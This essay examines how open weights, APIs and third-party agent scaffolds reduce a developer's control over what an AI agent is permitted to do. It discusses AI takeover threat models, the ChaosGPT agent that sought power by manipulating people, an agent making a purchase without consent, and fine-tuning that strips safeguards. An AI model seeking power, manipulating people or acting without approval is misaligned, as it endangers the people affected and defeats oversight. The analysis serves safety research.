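# How open weights and outside agent software limit developers' control over what AI systems are allowed to do

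## What developers control: capability and granted power

The developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) system can limit what the system does in two ways. One is to make the system less capable, for instance by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. The other is to build a capable system but restrict how it can act, for instance by giving it few tools and no money, and by requiring a person to approve each step. Limits on tools and money last only as long as the developer decides what the system gets. Once other people hold a copy, they decide what that copy gets. When they instead connect their own software to a system that the developer still runs, they share the decision with the developer.

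The same language model can do more or less depending on the access it is given. In a chat window, a person who asks how to pay an invoice gets a list of steps, and the invoice stays unpaid until the person acts. In another setting, a program runs the model on a computer with a shell (a text interface through which a user can command the whole machine), the login to a bank account and no approval step. The program passes the invoice to the model, the model writes a command as text, and the program executes the command and returns the bank's response to the model as more text. This repeats until the money has moved. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the ways AI could fail catastrophically, states that a system that can describe an action in text cannot necessarily perform it.

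The two settings share the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The scaffold, or harness, is the software that runs the model in a loop, connects it to tools and stores its memory. An agent is a model in a scaffold that takes actions toward a goal over many steps. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the model and decides what to connect it to. Capability here means what a model can do when someone prompts and equips it competently. Granted power means what someone has actually given it: tools, permissions, accounts, money, computing power and freedom to act without approval.

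*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, similarly separates factors intrinsic to a system (its capabilities and its propensities, meaning how it tends to behave) from extrinsic ones (where people deploy it, what it can reach and what it may do). The report treats capability as the behaviour a system could produce under ideal conditions, and how close a system comes to that limit depends partly on what it can access. With access to email, a system can use whatever skill it has at corresponding with people. With the power to open cloud accounts and manage credentials, it can allot itself computing resources or raise its own privileges. The report concentrates on extrinsic factors because researchers do not agree on which capabilities would let an AI escape human control, or at what level, whereas a policymaker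 can already ask what a given system is connected to.

### Permissions and resources

Granted power consists of permissions, which are what the operator allows, and resources, which are what the operator has to give, such as money, computing power and access to accounts. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, makes nearly the same distinction. It separates "access", the channels through which a system can affect the world, from authorisations to run code, move money or open accounts. In its example, a system with access to cloud computing has opportunities to copy itself onto new machines, whereas a customer service chatbot does not.

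An agent needs both resources and permission to act. Stix and colleagues describe one system that can read a social media site but has no permission to post, and another that has permission to post but no connection to the site. Neither can publish anything. Let C be the set of actions the model could carry out if fully equipped, R the set its resources make possible, and P the set the operator permits. The agent can then do whatever is in all three sets, C ∩ R ∩ P, plus anything it can do by breaking a rule or acquiring more resources on its own.

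Permissions are very easy to change. *Agentao* (2026) presents a harness with four modes. Read-only mode blocks anything that would alter a file. A single-project mode allows controlled edits, asks for approval before broad shell or network actions, and blocks destructive commands. Full access allows ordinary operations but keeps some checks on high-risk ones, and a planning mode lets the agent inspect and propose without writing anything. The same model can run in all four modes. Resources are harder to provide than permissions. A student with a laptop can grant an agent every permission but can't give it a data centre. A permissive operator and a rich one therefore pose different problems, at least until an agent can earn, borrow or steal the resources its operator lacks.

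The weights fix C until someone trains the model further, but they leave R and P entirely open. A file of weights contains no bank login and no working approval step. Training can instil a habit of asking first, but that habit is not a permission. OpenAI trained its agent Operator to seek the user's consent before irreversible actions such as purchases, yet Stix and colleagues cite a case in which a user told it only to find the cheapest option and it bought the item. A permission in the strict sense sits outside the model, in software that blocks the purchase whatever the model outputs. Anyone who holds the weights can decide whether to include that software.

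*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) draws the line between capability and granted power differently. It counts an agent's tools and credentials as part of its technical capability, and treats only the authority that a responsible party declares for the agent as separate. Under this scheme, gains in capability never expand the agent's authority. This is a sensible way to design a system that one organisation runs entirely. It is less helpful for asking what a developer controls, because it groups the weights, which come from the developer, with the credentials, which usually come from somebody else.

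### First critical tries

People who worry about advanced AI often say that humanity must get its safety right on the "first critical try", since a bad enough failure would leave nobody to learn from it. Joe Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, examines the phrase in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024). He first argues that the idea is somewhat less alarming than it sounds. Any act that would end badly if some assumption were false is a critical try with respect to that assumption. Drinking from a bottle of water is a critical try with respect to the assumption that the water isn't poisoned, but poison is so unlikely that people don't worry about it. People also learn from failures short of catastrophe, and they have succeeded at hard things the first time, such as the moon landing, by practising where less was at stake. The distinctive worry about AI is that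 such practice might not carry over, for example because an AI was working against the people testing it.

Carlsmith then ties the phrase to a "decisive strategic advantage", which he defines roughly as the ability to kill or disempower all humans if the AIs in question try. The first critical try comes when AIs first have it. From then on, humanity's survival depends on how those AIs choose, where before it could depend on what they were unable to do. He distinguishes four types:

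- Unilateral: one AI agent could take over if it tried, without the cooperation of any other.
- Coordination: a set of AI agents could take over if they worked together, and they are able to work together.
- Short-term correlation: humans would lose power if a set of agents all grabbed for it within a fairly short period, even without coordinating.
- Long-term correlation: the same, with the grabs spread over a fairly long period.

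Carlsmith thinks a unilateral advantage is the kind people can most plausibly prevent, by keeping the rest of the world strong enough relative to each single system. A coordination advantage is harder to prevent because the strength that holds one AI in check will probably come from other AIs. Cutting off communication between agents might help prevent coordination, but it does nothing against short-term correlation, where a war or one agent's visible revolt could prompt many others to act at about the same time. If the same actions were spread over a longer period, people would have time to notice and correct each one.

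In his footnotes, Carlsmith counts copies of the same weights as a single agent if they work toward the same impartially specified outcome, and as separate agents if each copy cares about what happens to itself. A thousand operators running the same downloaded model might therefore be running one agent or a thousand. He also grants that the ability to take over comes in degrees, so there may be no clear first moment when a system gains it, and each system in a series may simply be more likely to succeed than the last.

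### What sets the dangerous point

Under this definition, an AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage either by being very capable or by being given a lot of power. Carlsmith quotes a list by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer most associated with the phrase, that includes both routes. One entry is a system that is clever enough to build a nanosystem (molecular-scale machinery) and has been explicitly authorised to do so. Another is an equally clever system that can also get onto the internet without authorisation and pay a person to assemble the ingredients.

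If capability alone makes a model dangerous, the critical try may come inside the developer's building soon after training, and what anyone later connects to the model hardly matters. If the danger depends on how much power the model is granted, a developer might keep a very capable model safe by granting it little, and could learn from its behaviour in the meantime.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) firmly emphasize granted power over capability. They argue that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. Many of the limits on an AI's power are, and should be, outside the system, so that it cannot remove them by improving its own design. They also claim that controlling an AI without aligning it (giving it goals that match human intentions) "doesn't even seem particularly hard". *AI As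 Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply on the blog of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, lists that claim among six theses it rejects.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take the opposite side in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence. They say an AI under a dozen metres of concrete would be safe but useless. If it may instead talk to one person, Alice, so that she can bring new technology out of the conversation, she will have to do many things she does not fully understand. To that extent, she becomes the AI's arms and legs. They argue that any channel wide enough to make the AI useful also allows it to do harm. They add that the question has become quaint, because companies already connect their models to the internet and smaller actors connect each new model to every tool they can find.

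The argument about Alice is strong for a system whose work nobody can check, but much weaker in other cases. Read-only access to a database is useful and, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out, completely prevents one kind of damage. The AI could still cause harm in other ways if people or better-connected systems act on what it reports. If Alice receives a mathematical proof that a computer can verify line by line, she can benefit from it without having to trust its source.

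The more capable a system is, the less granted power it probably needs to be dangerous. A weak model with a shell and a bank login can lose its operator's money, but no further permission would make it a threat to humanity. A model far beyond human ability might need only the conversation with Alice to become one. Models between these extremes are dangerous only when granted a lot of power, so withholding power is a real strategy for them. Nobody can say how wide this middle range is while researchers disagree about the capability thresholds. Models in that range also may not stay limited. Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to push people to grant their systems more power, since every limit also makes a system less useful, and they think it plausible that more advanced systems will persuade people to hand over more.

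### Who does the giving

The idea of keeping a capable model safe by limiting its permissions assumes, usually without saying so, that the developer grants those permissions. Stix and colleagues at one point define a permission by whether a system is "enabled by its developers" to use its capabilities, although elsewhere they acknowledge that users can grant permissions too, warning that an AI might persuade them to grant more. Narayanan and Kapoor don't rely on developers alone. They base their hope on individuals, organisations, institutions and policymakers all having some control over deployment, which gives many people a chance to be careful. But if one careless operator is enough to cause a disaster, such widely shared control is instead a reason for concern.

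The premise fits a developer that offers a model only inside its own product and chooses every tool in it, but much of the industry works differently. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026), on agents that operate a computer as a person would, divides control among four groups. Developers shape how the model tends to behave. Deployment teams connect it to channels, tools and permissions. Operators and end users handle approvals while it runs, and others manage the plugins and registries that extend it later. On this account, careful training may not make a deployment safe if it gives the model broad permissions. A developer's tests before release therefore cover only the configurations the developer thought to build.

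The premise fails in two ways. One is that other people can obtain the weights, either because the developer publishes them, making the model an open-weight model, or because they are leaked or stolen. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed and publicly documented theft as of December 2025, but judged that AI data centres might not withstand the most capable attackers. In each case, the new holder supplies all of R and all of P, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

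The premise also partly fails for a closed model, whose weights stay with the developer or its chosen hosts. Outsiders often use such a model through an API, an interface that lets their software send requests to a model running on someone else's computers. They can build a scaffold around those requests and connect it to anything they own. The developer still receives each request and can refuse it or close the account. It may also be able to read a description of the tools, because the scaffold has to tell the model what they are. But it cannot see what the tools are connected to. A tool labelled as a payment function may draw on a test account or on all of a company's funds, and the model can receive the same text in both cases.

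## The argument that one careless operator is enough

Some of the people who download a model's weights will be careful about what they let it do and some won't, and the careful ones have no hold over the rest. The case for worrying about this starts with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Many people and organisations hold the weights.
2. They differ in how much power they are willing to grant the model.
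3. No holder can veto what another holder grants, and neither can the developer.
4. So the most power anyone grants the model depends on the most permissive holder, whatever the developer would have preferred and however careful the average holder is.

If N holders grant a model amounts of power g₁, g₂, …, g_N, the largest grant, max(g₁, …, g_N), is the one that matters. Even if ninety-nine holders approve every payment by hand, the hundredth can let the model pay anyone without approval.

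There is decent evidence for each premise. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, sorts the possible users of a published model into four tiers, from ordinary users with ready-made tools to organisations with resources comparable to a developer's. A release reaches all four tiers, and nobody can exclude any of them. As for caution, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned (trained further) specifically to disable safeguards. Nobody holds a veto either, since people can use downloaded weights in ways beyond the developer's "visibility, influence, or intent" (*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, 2026).

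Taking a maximum assumes that amounts of granted power can be ranked, which is only roughly true, since a holder can grant broad permissions but have few resources. A conclusion about disaster also requires a premise beyond the four steps, namely that some holder grants the model enough power to do irreversible harm. Most of the disagreement is about this premise.

The same reasoning applies to developers. Andrew Dickson argued in 2025 that if even one laboratory keeps publishing powerful models, the others' restraint does little to reduce the total risk. In his view, one publicly available model creates roughly the same risk of losing control as opening every model of that capability would.

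This is right about access, since an operator who wants a model of a given strength needs only one. It is less convincing about the models themselves, because two equally capable models may behave differently when someone gives them power. If, for illustration, each of five models had an independent 10% chance of having a tendency to seize control, publishing one would carry a 10% chance of releasing such a model, and publishing all five would carry a 41% chance. So Dickson's "roughly" holds better for harm that people do on purpose with a model than for harm that a model does on its own.

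Developers can also reverse Dickson's reasoning to defend a release. Tse and colleagues say that an open model adds minimal risk if it only repeats capabilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere. Nearly all the responsibility would then fall on whoever published those capabilities first. But each new model is usually a little better than the last, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases in risk can add up to a substantial one.

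### The unilateralist's curse

The theory behind this argument is older than open-weight language models. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group in which any member can take a step that affects everyone. Each member wants the common good and acts only if the step looks beneficial. The curse is that if the step is harmful, a larger group is more likely to contain someone who misjudges it badly enough to go ahead.

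In the model, the step has a true value V*, which may be negative. Each of N agents sees V* plus a random error, drawn independently from a distribution with cumulative function F, and acts if the sum is positive. When V* is negative, the chance that a given agent wrongly acts is p = 1 − F(−V*), and the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1 and a true value of −1, p is about 0.16. The chance that at least one agent acts is then about 50% with four agents and 97% with twenty.

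The model assumes that nobody is selfish or biased towards action. The average of everyone's estimates would be close to the truth, especially in a large group, but the highest estimate determines whether anyone acts, and it gets further from the truth as the group grows. One of the paper's historical cases is Thomas Austin, a grazier who released European rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have introduced rabbits. Austin reportedly thought that "a few rabbits could do little harm", but they destroyed large areas of farmland.

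The unilateralist's curse describes a developer's decision to publish better than an operator's decision to grant power. Developers are few, they generally say they are weighing public benefits against public risks, and they can't take a release back. An operator who switches off the approval step usually has no view about the common good and only wants a routine task done, such as paying invoices. A reader's comment on *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an essay against the idea, notes that if people act for reasons other than the common good, the model no longer implies that they act more often than they should. That is correct, but the four steps don't depend on motive. If each operator has some chance of granting too much power, then enough operators make such a grant likely.

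The difference between developers and operators matters more for the remedies. Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position hold back enough that the group as a whole would act no more often than it should. Each could demand stronger evidence before acting. In one version of the model, an agent acting alone should proceed on any positive estimate of the action's value, but each of four agents should wait for an estimate of at least 1, a full standard deviation of the error. The group could also vote or let one member decide. Five developers might manage something like this, but a hundred thousand anonymous downloaders could not, since they don't know who the others are and many wouldn't comply if they did. Obeying national law does not solve the problem either, because the country that judges the step most favourably is the most likely to permit it.

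*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people who acted against prevailing opinion, such as Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman, have done far more good than harm. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is not at all clear that following their principle throughout history would have made things better, though they suggest that past societies may have had other strong pressures against acting alone, which the curse helped to offset. The record is also a poor guide to a step that could go wrong only once, because we would expect to see a long run of beneficial dissenters whether or not some future step is fatal.

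*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) offers a better reason for calm. Armstrong accepts the theory but says that institutions often contain the problem in practice. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, even knowing that rival researchers might have rejected it, because later trials exist to catch the dangers. He thinks the curse is most serious for rare extreme disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he names future AI as a case of all three. His argument applies to published weights only if something can catch the dangers between an operator's decision and its effects, as later trials do for drugs. A bank that queries an odd transfer provides such a check for one kind of harm, but there may be none for a model running on its operator's own machines.

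### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom later considered the case in which very few actors, or only one, could ruin everybody. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he imagines that physicists had found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Most people would never do it. But if one person in a million did, out of hatred, delusion or curiosity, that would be about 8,000 people in a world of eight billion, and they would soon destroy the world's cities.

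The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, the world cannot reliably solve problems that need every state's cooperation, and human motives vary widely. Some people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so severely harmed them. Devastation here means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall in global output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

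The holders of a published model are in much the same condition. But Bostrom's danger requires somebody who wants destruction, or at least wants to see what happens, while the argument about careless operators requires only somebody who doesn't bother to prevent destruction, and there are surely many more such people. The argument also requires a model that would do great harm on its own initiative once it had the means, which the danger from a homemade bomb does not.

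Two of Bostrom's scenarios show how much depends on the damage a single act can do. In both, five semi-skilled people need a year to succeed, and the supply of willing people is the same. In one scenario they produce a bulky nuclear device of a few kilotons, and most cities would probably survive. In the other they produce a pathogen that can kill billions from a single point of release, and civilisation would probably end within a few years.

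Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual through persuasion would cut this kind of risk by only perhaps 5% or 10%, because nobody knows in advance how many willing people a given technology would need. The number might be one, or thousands. If it is equally likely to fall anywhere across three to six orders of magnitude, halving the supply of willing people changes the outcome only when the number needed is between half the original supply and all of it. That band covers 0.3 of an order of magnitude, which is 5% to 10% of the range.

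Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false. The economist Robin Hanson doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018) he also warns of the costs of relying too much on governance. A reader can agree with Hanson about technology in general and still worry about a particular model.

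### The arithmetic

Suppose N operators hold a model and each, independently of the rest, has a probability p of granting it full autonomy, meaning broad tools and no approval step. The chance that a given operator does not is 1 − p, the chance that none of them does is (1 − p)^N, and so the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

With the invented values p = 1/10,000 and N = 100,000, the chance that somebody makes the grant is about 0.99995. This chance depends mainly on the product Np, the expected number of grants, which is ten here. A grant is unlikely when Np is well below 1 and nearly certain when it is well above 1.

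| Operators | Chance of at least one grant, p = 1 in 10,000 | Chance of at least one grant, p = 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | 63% |

For any fixed p above zero, the chance that at least one operator grants autonomy approaches certainty as N grows. In the example with 100,000 operators, a campaign that made each one half as likely to grant autonomy would lower that chance from 99.995% to 99.3%. A safety plan that needs every operator to show restraint will therefore fail once there are enough operators, unless something makes the reckless choice impossible rather than just rare.

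Given its assumptions, the argument shows that somebody will almost certainly grant an AI system full autonomy, but it doesn't establish how likely such a grant is to end in catastrophe. If q is that probability, the chance that somebody makes a grant and that it ends in catastrophe is 0.99995 × q, or almost exactly q. The risk from publishing the weights is therefore negligible if q is one in a billion, but about one half if q is one half.

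Ten expected grants mean ten chances for something to go wrong. How much that adds to the risk depends on why a grant would be dangerous. If the danger came from chance circumstances specific to each operator, the risks would be independent, and the chance of at least one dangerous grant would be 1 − (1 − pq)^N, or about 63% at q = 10%. But the operators are running the same weights. If the danger comes from what the model is able and inclined to do, then either all ten grants are dangerous or none is, and the chance stays at about 10%. The true figure is probably somewhere between, since the copies share a character but their operators' resources and surroundings differ.

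Additional years raise the chance of a grant, as additional operators do. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) applies the same formula to E independent actors who could each end civilisation, each with probability P per year of doing so. The median time to disaster is then about 0.7/(E × P) years. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (Sotos, 2021) gives the example of molecular biologists who each have a one-in-a-million chance per year. The median is 231 years with 3,000 of them and 23 years with 30,000. A published model stays published, so the chance of a grant accumulates over many years even if the yearly p is small.

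### ChaosGPT

In April 2023 somebody gave an AI system autonomy and told it to destroy humanity. The system, ChaosGPT, was a modified version of Auto-GPT, a harness for building agents. According to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*, it ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and could browse the web, read and save files, execute code and communicate with other GPT agents. Its creator described it as a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI" and gave it five goals, including world domination and immortality. The Quint, an Indian news site, reports that the user turned on "continuous mode" despite a warning that it could "run forever or carry out actions you would not usually authorize".

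ChaosGPT searched Google for the most destructive weapon ever built and found the Soviet Tsar Bomba of 1961. It concluded that it would need more power to get such a weapon, and that the way to gain power was to manipulate people, starting on Twitter. It then posted some tweets about how destructive and selfish humans are, which was all it accomplished, according to The Decoder.

So at least one person has already done what the premise says someone will do. This person went beyond carelessness by writing the destructive goal into the program and dismissing an explicit warning. The grant alone was harmless because the model was weak and its operator had given it almost no resources beyond a computer and a social media account. In the notation above, ChaosGPT shows that p is greater than zero and that q was close to zero for GPT-3.5. It provides very little evidence about q for a much stronger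 model.

ChaosGPT may not even be a good guide to p for a model that really could kill people. The experiment ran on YouTube, partly as entertainment, and its creator could reasonably assume that nothing terrible would happen. If people came to believe that a model could kill them, most of those who would play this joke would stop. It is hard to guess how many would continue, though Bostrom's residual suggests that some would. ChaosGPT also didn't use published weights. It ran on GPT-3.5, a closed model, and OpenAI could have cut off the account.

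### Objections

An operator who grants an AI every permission may have few resources to give it. Sotos gives the example of Joseph Stalin, who could kill a million people in two years through the Soviet security services but could not have done so in Switzerland. Tse and colleagues add that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which concentrates this risk among well-resourced actors. The N in the formula should then count only permissive operators who also have the means. Sotos counts this way for nuclear weapons, whose designs are comparatively well known, and estimates that only about two actors, the leaders of the United States and Russia, could end civilisation with them. If only 200 organisations could run a dangerous model at the necessary scale, the chance that at least one would grant the permissions would be 2% at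 p = 1/10,000, instead of near certainty.

This objection is serious, and it probably explains why the frightening versions of the argument, which count every download as a separate threat, are wrong. But some of the worry remains. Rich organisations can be careless, and they have commercial reasons to remove approval steps. If their p were 1 in 100, a grant would be 87% likely among 200 of them. Skill also spreads more easily than hardware. Tse and colleagues point out that one professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for anyone to download. The objection therefore works well for harms that need thousands of copies running at once, but poorly for those that need one copy and a patient operator.

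A misaligned model might also obtain resources that its operator never had, in which case max(g₁, …, g_N) would understate the power it ends up with. ChaosGPT made a crude attempt at this and got no further than posting on Twitter. A capable model would presumably do better, but it would still depend on what banks, cloud companies and individuals let it do, and on how long physical things take to make. Sotos notes that even a superintelligence whose plan required seven billion doses of smallpox would have to wait for them, which would give people time to interfere. If models become good at acquiring resources, the most permissive operator matters less, because the ordinary grants that average operators make every day would give a misaligned model enough to start with.

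Governments and large companies will usually have more computing power than a careless operator, and often stronger models, and they can use both to find and stop a system that has got loose. People who see loss of control as mainly a problem inside the laboratories rely on something like this defence. If defenders stop 99 dangerous grants in 100, q falls by a factor of 100, far more than appeals to operators could be expected to achieve. Tse and colleagues observe that open weights can also help defenders, by letting them adapt a model to their own systems, provided that defences improve faster than attackers' capabilities. Whether 99 in 100 is realistic depends on the harm. Defenders can patch software and freeze accounts within hours or days. A pathogen that is already spreading is much harder to stop, even if the defenders have a better model.

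The assumption that operators decide independently is false, because they use the same few harnesses, copy each other's settings and read the same news. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the one harness everybody uses allows autonomous running at all. If it doesn't, p is zero for everyone, and if it does, p is 1/5,000. The average is still 1/10,000, but with 100,000 operators the chance of at least one grant drops from 99.995% to about 50%. Shared defaults can protect people in a way the simple formula doesn't account for. But they can also make things worse when they fail, because there would then be about twenty grants, possibly all at once, which would resemble what Carlsmith calls short-term correlation.

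By contrast, Sotos shows that when actors differ in how likely they are to act but the average likelihood stays the same, the first disaster tends to come sooner. A single actor who is certain to act brings it immediately. A shared default also restrains only the operators who keep it. An operator with the weights can write another harness, so the default mostly restrains people who were less of a worry to begin with.

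None of these replies gives a value for q, and without one the argument cannot show that publishing a given model is a mistake. Even with one, a developer would have to weigh the risk against what people gain from open models, including safety research that requires the weights. The argument does rule out the common practice of deciding based on how a model behaves when its developer runs it. Tse and colleagues draw that conclusion for deliberate misuse. They argue that developers should judge an open-weight model by the most that a well-resourced actor could get out of it, and treat it as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one.

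They do not extend this to loss of control, which their framework leaves out because they see "no substantial evidence" that open release makes it worse than closed release does. Z.AI publishes open-weight models and so has an interest in the question, but the statement fairly describes the record so far. That record would look the same if q had been close to zero for every model yet published and were about to rise. A developer deciding about a stronger model would need evidence about that model's q, from tests that give it the tools and freedom its least careful holder would.

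## What each level of access lets a developer control

How much a developer can do about a careless operator depends on the operator's level of access to the model. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) orders six access levels from closed to open: fully closed, gradual or staged release, hosted access, cloud or API access, downloadable weights, and fully open release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has seven levels. It leaves out staged release and separates an API that only answers requests from one that also lets customers fine-tune the model. It also splits public weights into three levels, depending on whether the training code and data come with them and on what conditions.

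Both lists range from developers that release nothing to developers that release everything. A slightly different list is more useful for working out who decides what an agent can do. The three levels of public weights can count as one, because publishing the training data doesn't change a developer's control over a downloaded copy. Neither list has a level for stolen weights or for weights that a cloud company or a customer holds under contract. The newer list also lacks a level for partners the developer has vetted.

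*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists what a developer can do with a model it hosts: monitor use, limit the rate of requests, detect and investigate abuse, revoke a user's access, update the safeguards and discontinue the model. The list omits choosing an agent's tools and requiring a person to approve its actions. These two controls most directly determine how much power the agent is given, and they are the first that a developer loses.

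A developer can impose any of these controls technically or by contract. Under a technical control, a request fails immediately unless the developer's software allows it. A contract term forbids something the other party can still do. To enforce it, the developer has to discover the breach, identify who was responsible, and persuade that party to comply or a court to intervene. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani et al., 2025) notes that terms of use and customised licences can be difficult to enforce. They work best alongside technical controls, since a developer that spots a breach in its own logs can close the account the same day.

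In the table, "yes" means the developer has technical control. "Host" means the company running the model has that control, and the developer must ask it to act. "Contract" means the developer can only enforce a contract term after someone breaks it. The entries are based on who runs which software and what the agreements allow. They don't measure how well developers use the controls they have.

| Access level | Choose tools | Require approval | See use | Limit volume | Update safeguards | Ban a user | Withdraw the model |
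|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vetted partners, through an API | Contract | Contract | Requests only | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Developer's own product | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| API | Contract | Contract | Requests only | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| API with fine-tuning | Contract | Contract | Requests only | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
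| Licensed host: public cloud | Contract | Contract | Host | Host | Host | Host | Host |
| Licensed holder: closed network | Contract | Contract | No | Contract | If the holder agrees | Contract | Contract |
| Downloadable weights | Contract | Contract | No | Contract | No | Contract | No |
| Stolen or leaked weights | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |

A developer has much less control over a model used through its API than over one used in its own product, because it loses technical control of tools and approvals. It keeps the other five controls while the weights stay on its own machines or those of its cloud hosts, and loses all five once the weights leave those machines. The usual division into open and closed models reflects only this second loss.

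### Internal use and vetted partners

A developer that keeps a model to itself has all seven controls. Its researchers may still carelessly skip an approval step when they are in a hurry, but the developer can revoke the permission as soon as it notices.

A developer that vets its partners decides who the operators are, but not necessarily what they build. In April 2026 Anthropic considered its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, too dangerous to release broadly because it was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws, so it restricted the model to a programme for securing critical software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions over 40 further organisations. By June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and the company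 was adding about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, which each had to meet its security requirements before getting access.

Participants reached the model through Anthropic's API and three cloud services, so they could connect it to their own code and tools. Anthropic had picked roughly 200 operators and let them decide much of what the model was allowed to do. Limiting access to this group reduces the number of operators who might be careless, and the vetting presumably lowers the chance that any one of them is. This protects strongly against strangers who would misuse the model on purpose, but less so against a model that might misbehave on its own, because the partners maintain software that, in many cases, more than 100 million people depend on.

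On June 9 Anthropic released one underlying model at two access levels. Claude Fable 5 went on general release with strong safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small number of trusted partners. The split was still in place in September, when the successor Fable 5.1 was generally available and Mythos 5.1 was not, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Vetting and safeguards can evidently substitute for each other to some extent. Restricting a model this way mainly gives temporary protection, though. Anthropic itself expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and thought they might release them without safeguards against misuse.

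### From the product to the API

Suppose a company wants an agent to manage its servers by installing updates, restarting crashed programs and deleting old files. If the company uses the developer's own product, the developer decides whether the agent gets a shell. The developer can also restrict the agent to a short list of commands and make the software hold every deletion until an employee approves it. The company's staff can't remove these approvals unless the developer has provided a setting for that. If the product lets customers plug in their own tools, the developer gives up part of this control and the product is closer to an API.

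When the company uses the model through an API, it writes the scaffold itself. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, a guide for programmers, divides tools by where their code runs. Server tools, such as web search, run on Anthropic's machines, and Anthropic can change or remove them. Client tools, including the shell, run in the customer's application. If the model outputs a command to delete a directory on one of the company's servers, the company's program controls whether a person is consulted before the command runs. The developer can train the model to request approval and can require human approval in its terms, but none of its software stands between the command and the server.

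The text passes through the developer on its way to the customer, so the developer can block a command before the customer's program receives it. Anthropic does this for certain cybersecurity requests to Fable 5. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check the requests and outputs, and when they flag one, an older model answers instead. The developer can't stop a command it has already sent, and it has to judge commands from the text alone, without seeing what the customer's tools are connected to.

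Monitoring use and banning users both have practical limits. Anthropic requires customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it can investigate attempts to get around Fable 5's safeguards. It writes in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that this policy "carries real costs for us with customers". A ban applies to an account, so a banned user may come back through another one, and Solaiman and colleagues point out that people steal and leak the keys that identify API accounts.

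An API that also offers fine-tuning weakens the safeguards inside the model. The customer supplies training examples and the developer runs the training, which can override the model's earlier safety training even if the customer means no harm. The filters around the model stay in place, and the developer can still inspect the examples and delete the altered model, since its weights never leave the developer's machines. Toh and Jain cite an experiment that stripped a closed model's protections through its fine-tuning API, but stress that a provider can detect such an attack and revoke access.

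### Weights on somebody else's machines

Many customers use closed models through a cloud company that runs them under licence. On Bedrock, the model service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), model developers cannot enter the accounts where AWS runs their models, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. AWS may run automated checks for breaches of its own terms and the developers' terms. The ability to see how customers use the models has therefore moved from the developer to the host.

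A developer can still negotiate how the host uses its access to customers' prompts and outputs. For Fable 5 and its successors, Anthropic requires that someone be able to review what customers do. According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS keeps prompts and outputs for up to 30 days and its staff may read them, but Anthropic doesn't receive them. If a customer hasn't agreed to this, the model shows as unavailable and requests to it fail. Some customers can apply for an exemption. An earlier version of the page described a setting that let AWS share this data with developers, and some models required it, so who can see the data can change within months.

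If the company with the servers uses Bedrock, an AWS reviewer might notice that its agent is deleting things it shouldn't. Anthropic would find out only if AWS told it, and would presumably have to ask AWS to cut the customer off. This arrangement works reasonably well as long as the host is a large business with its own reasons to prevent abuse.

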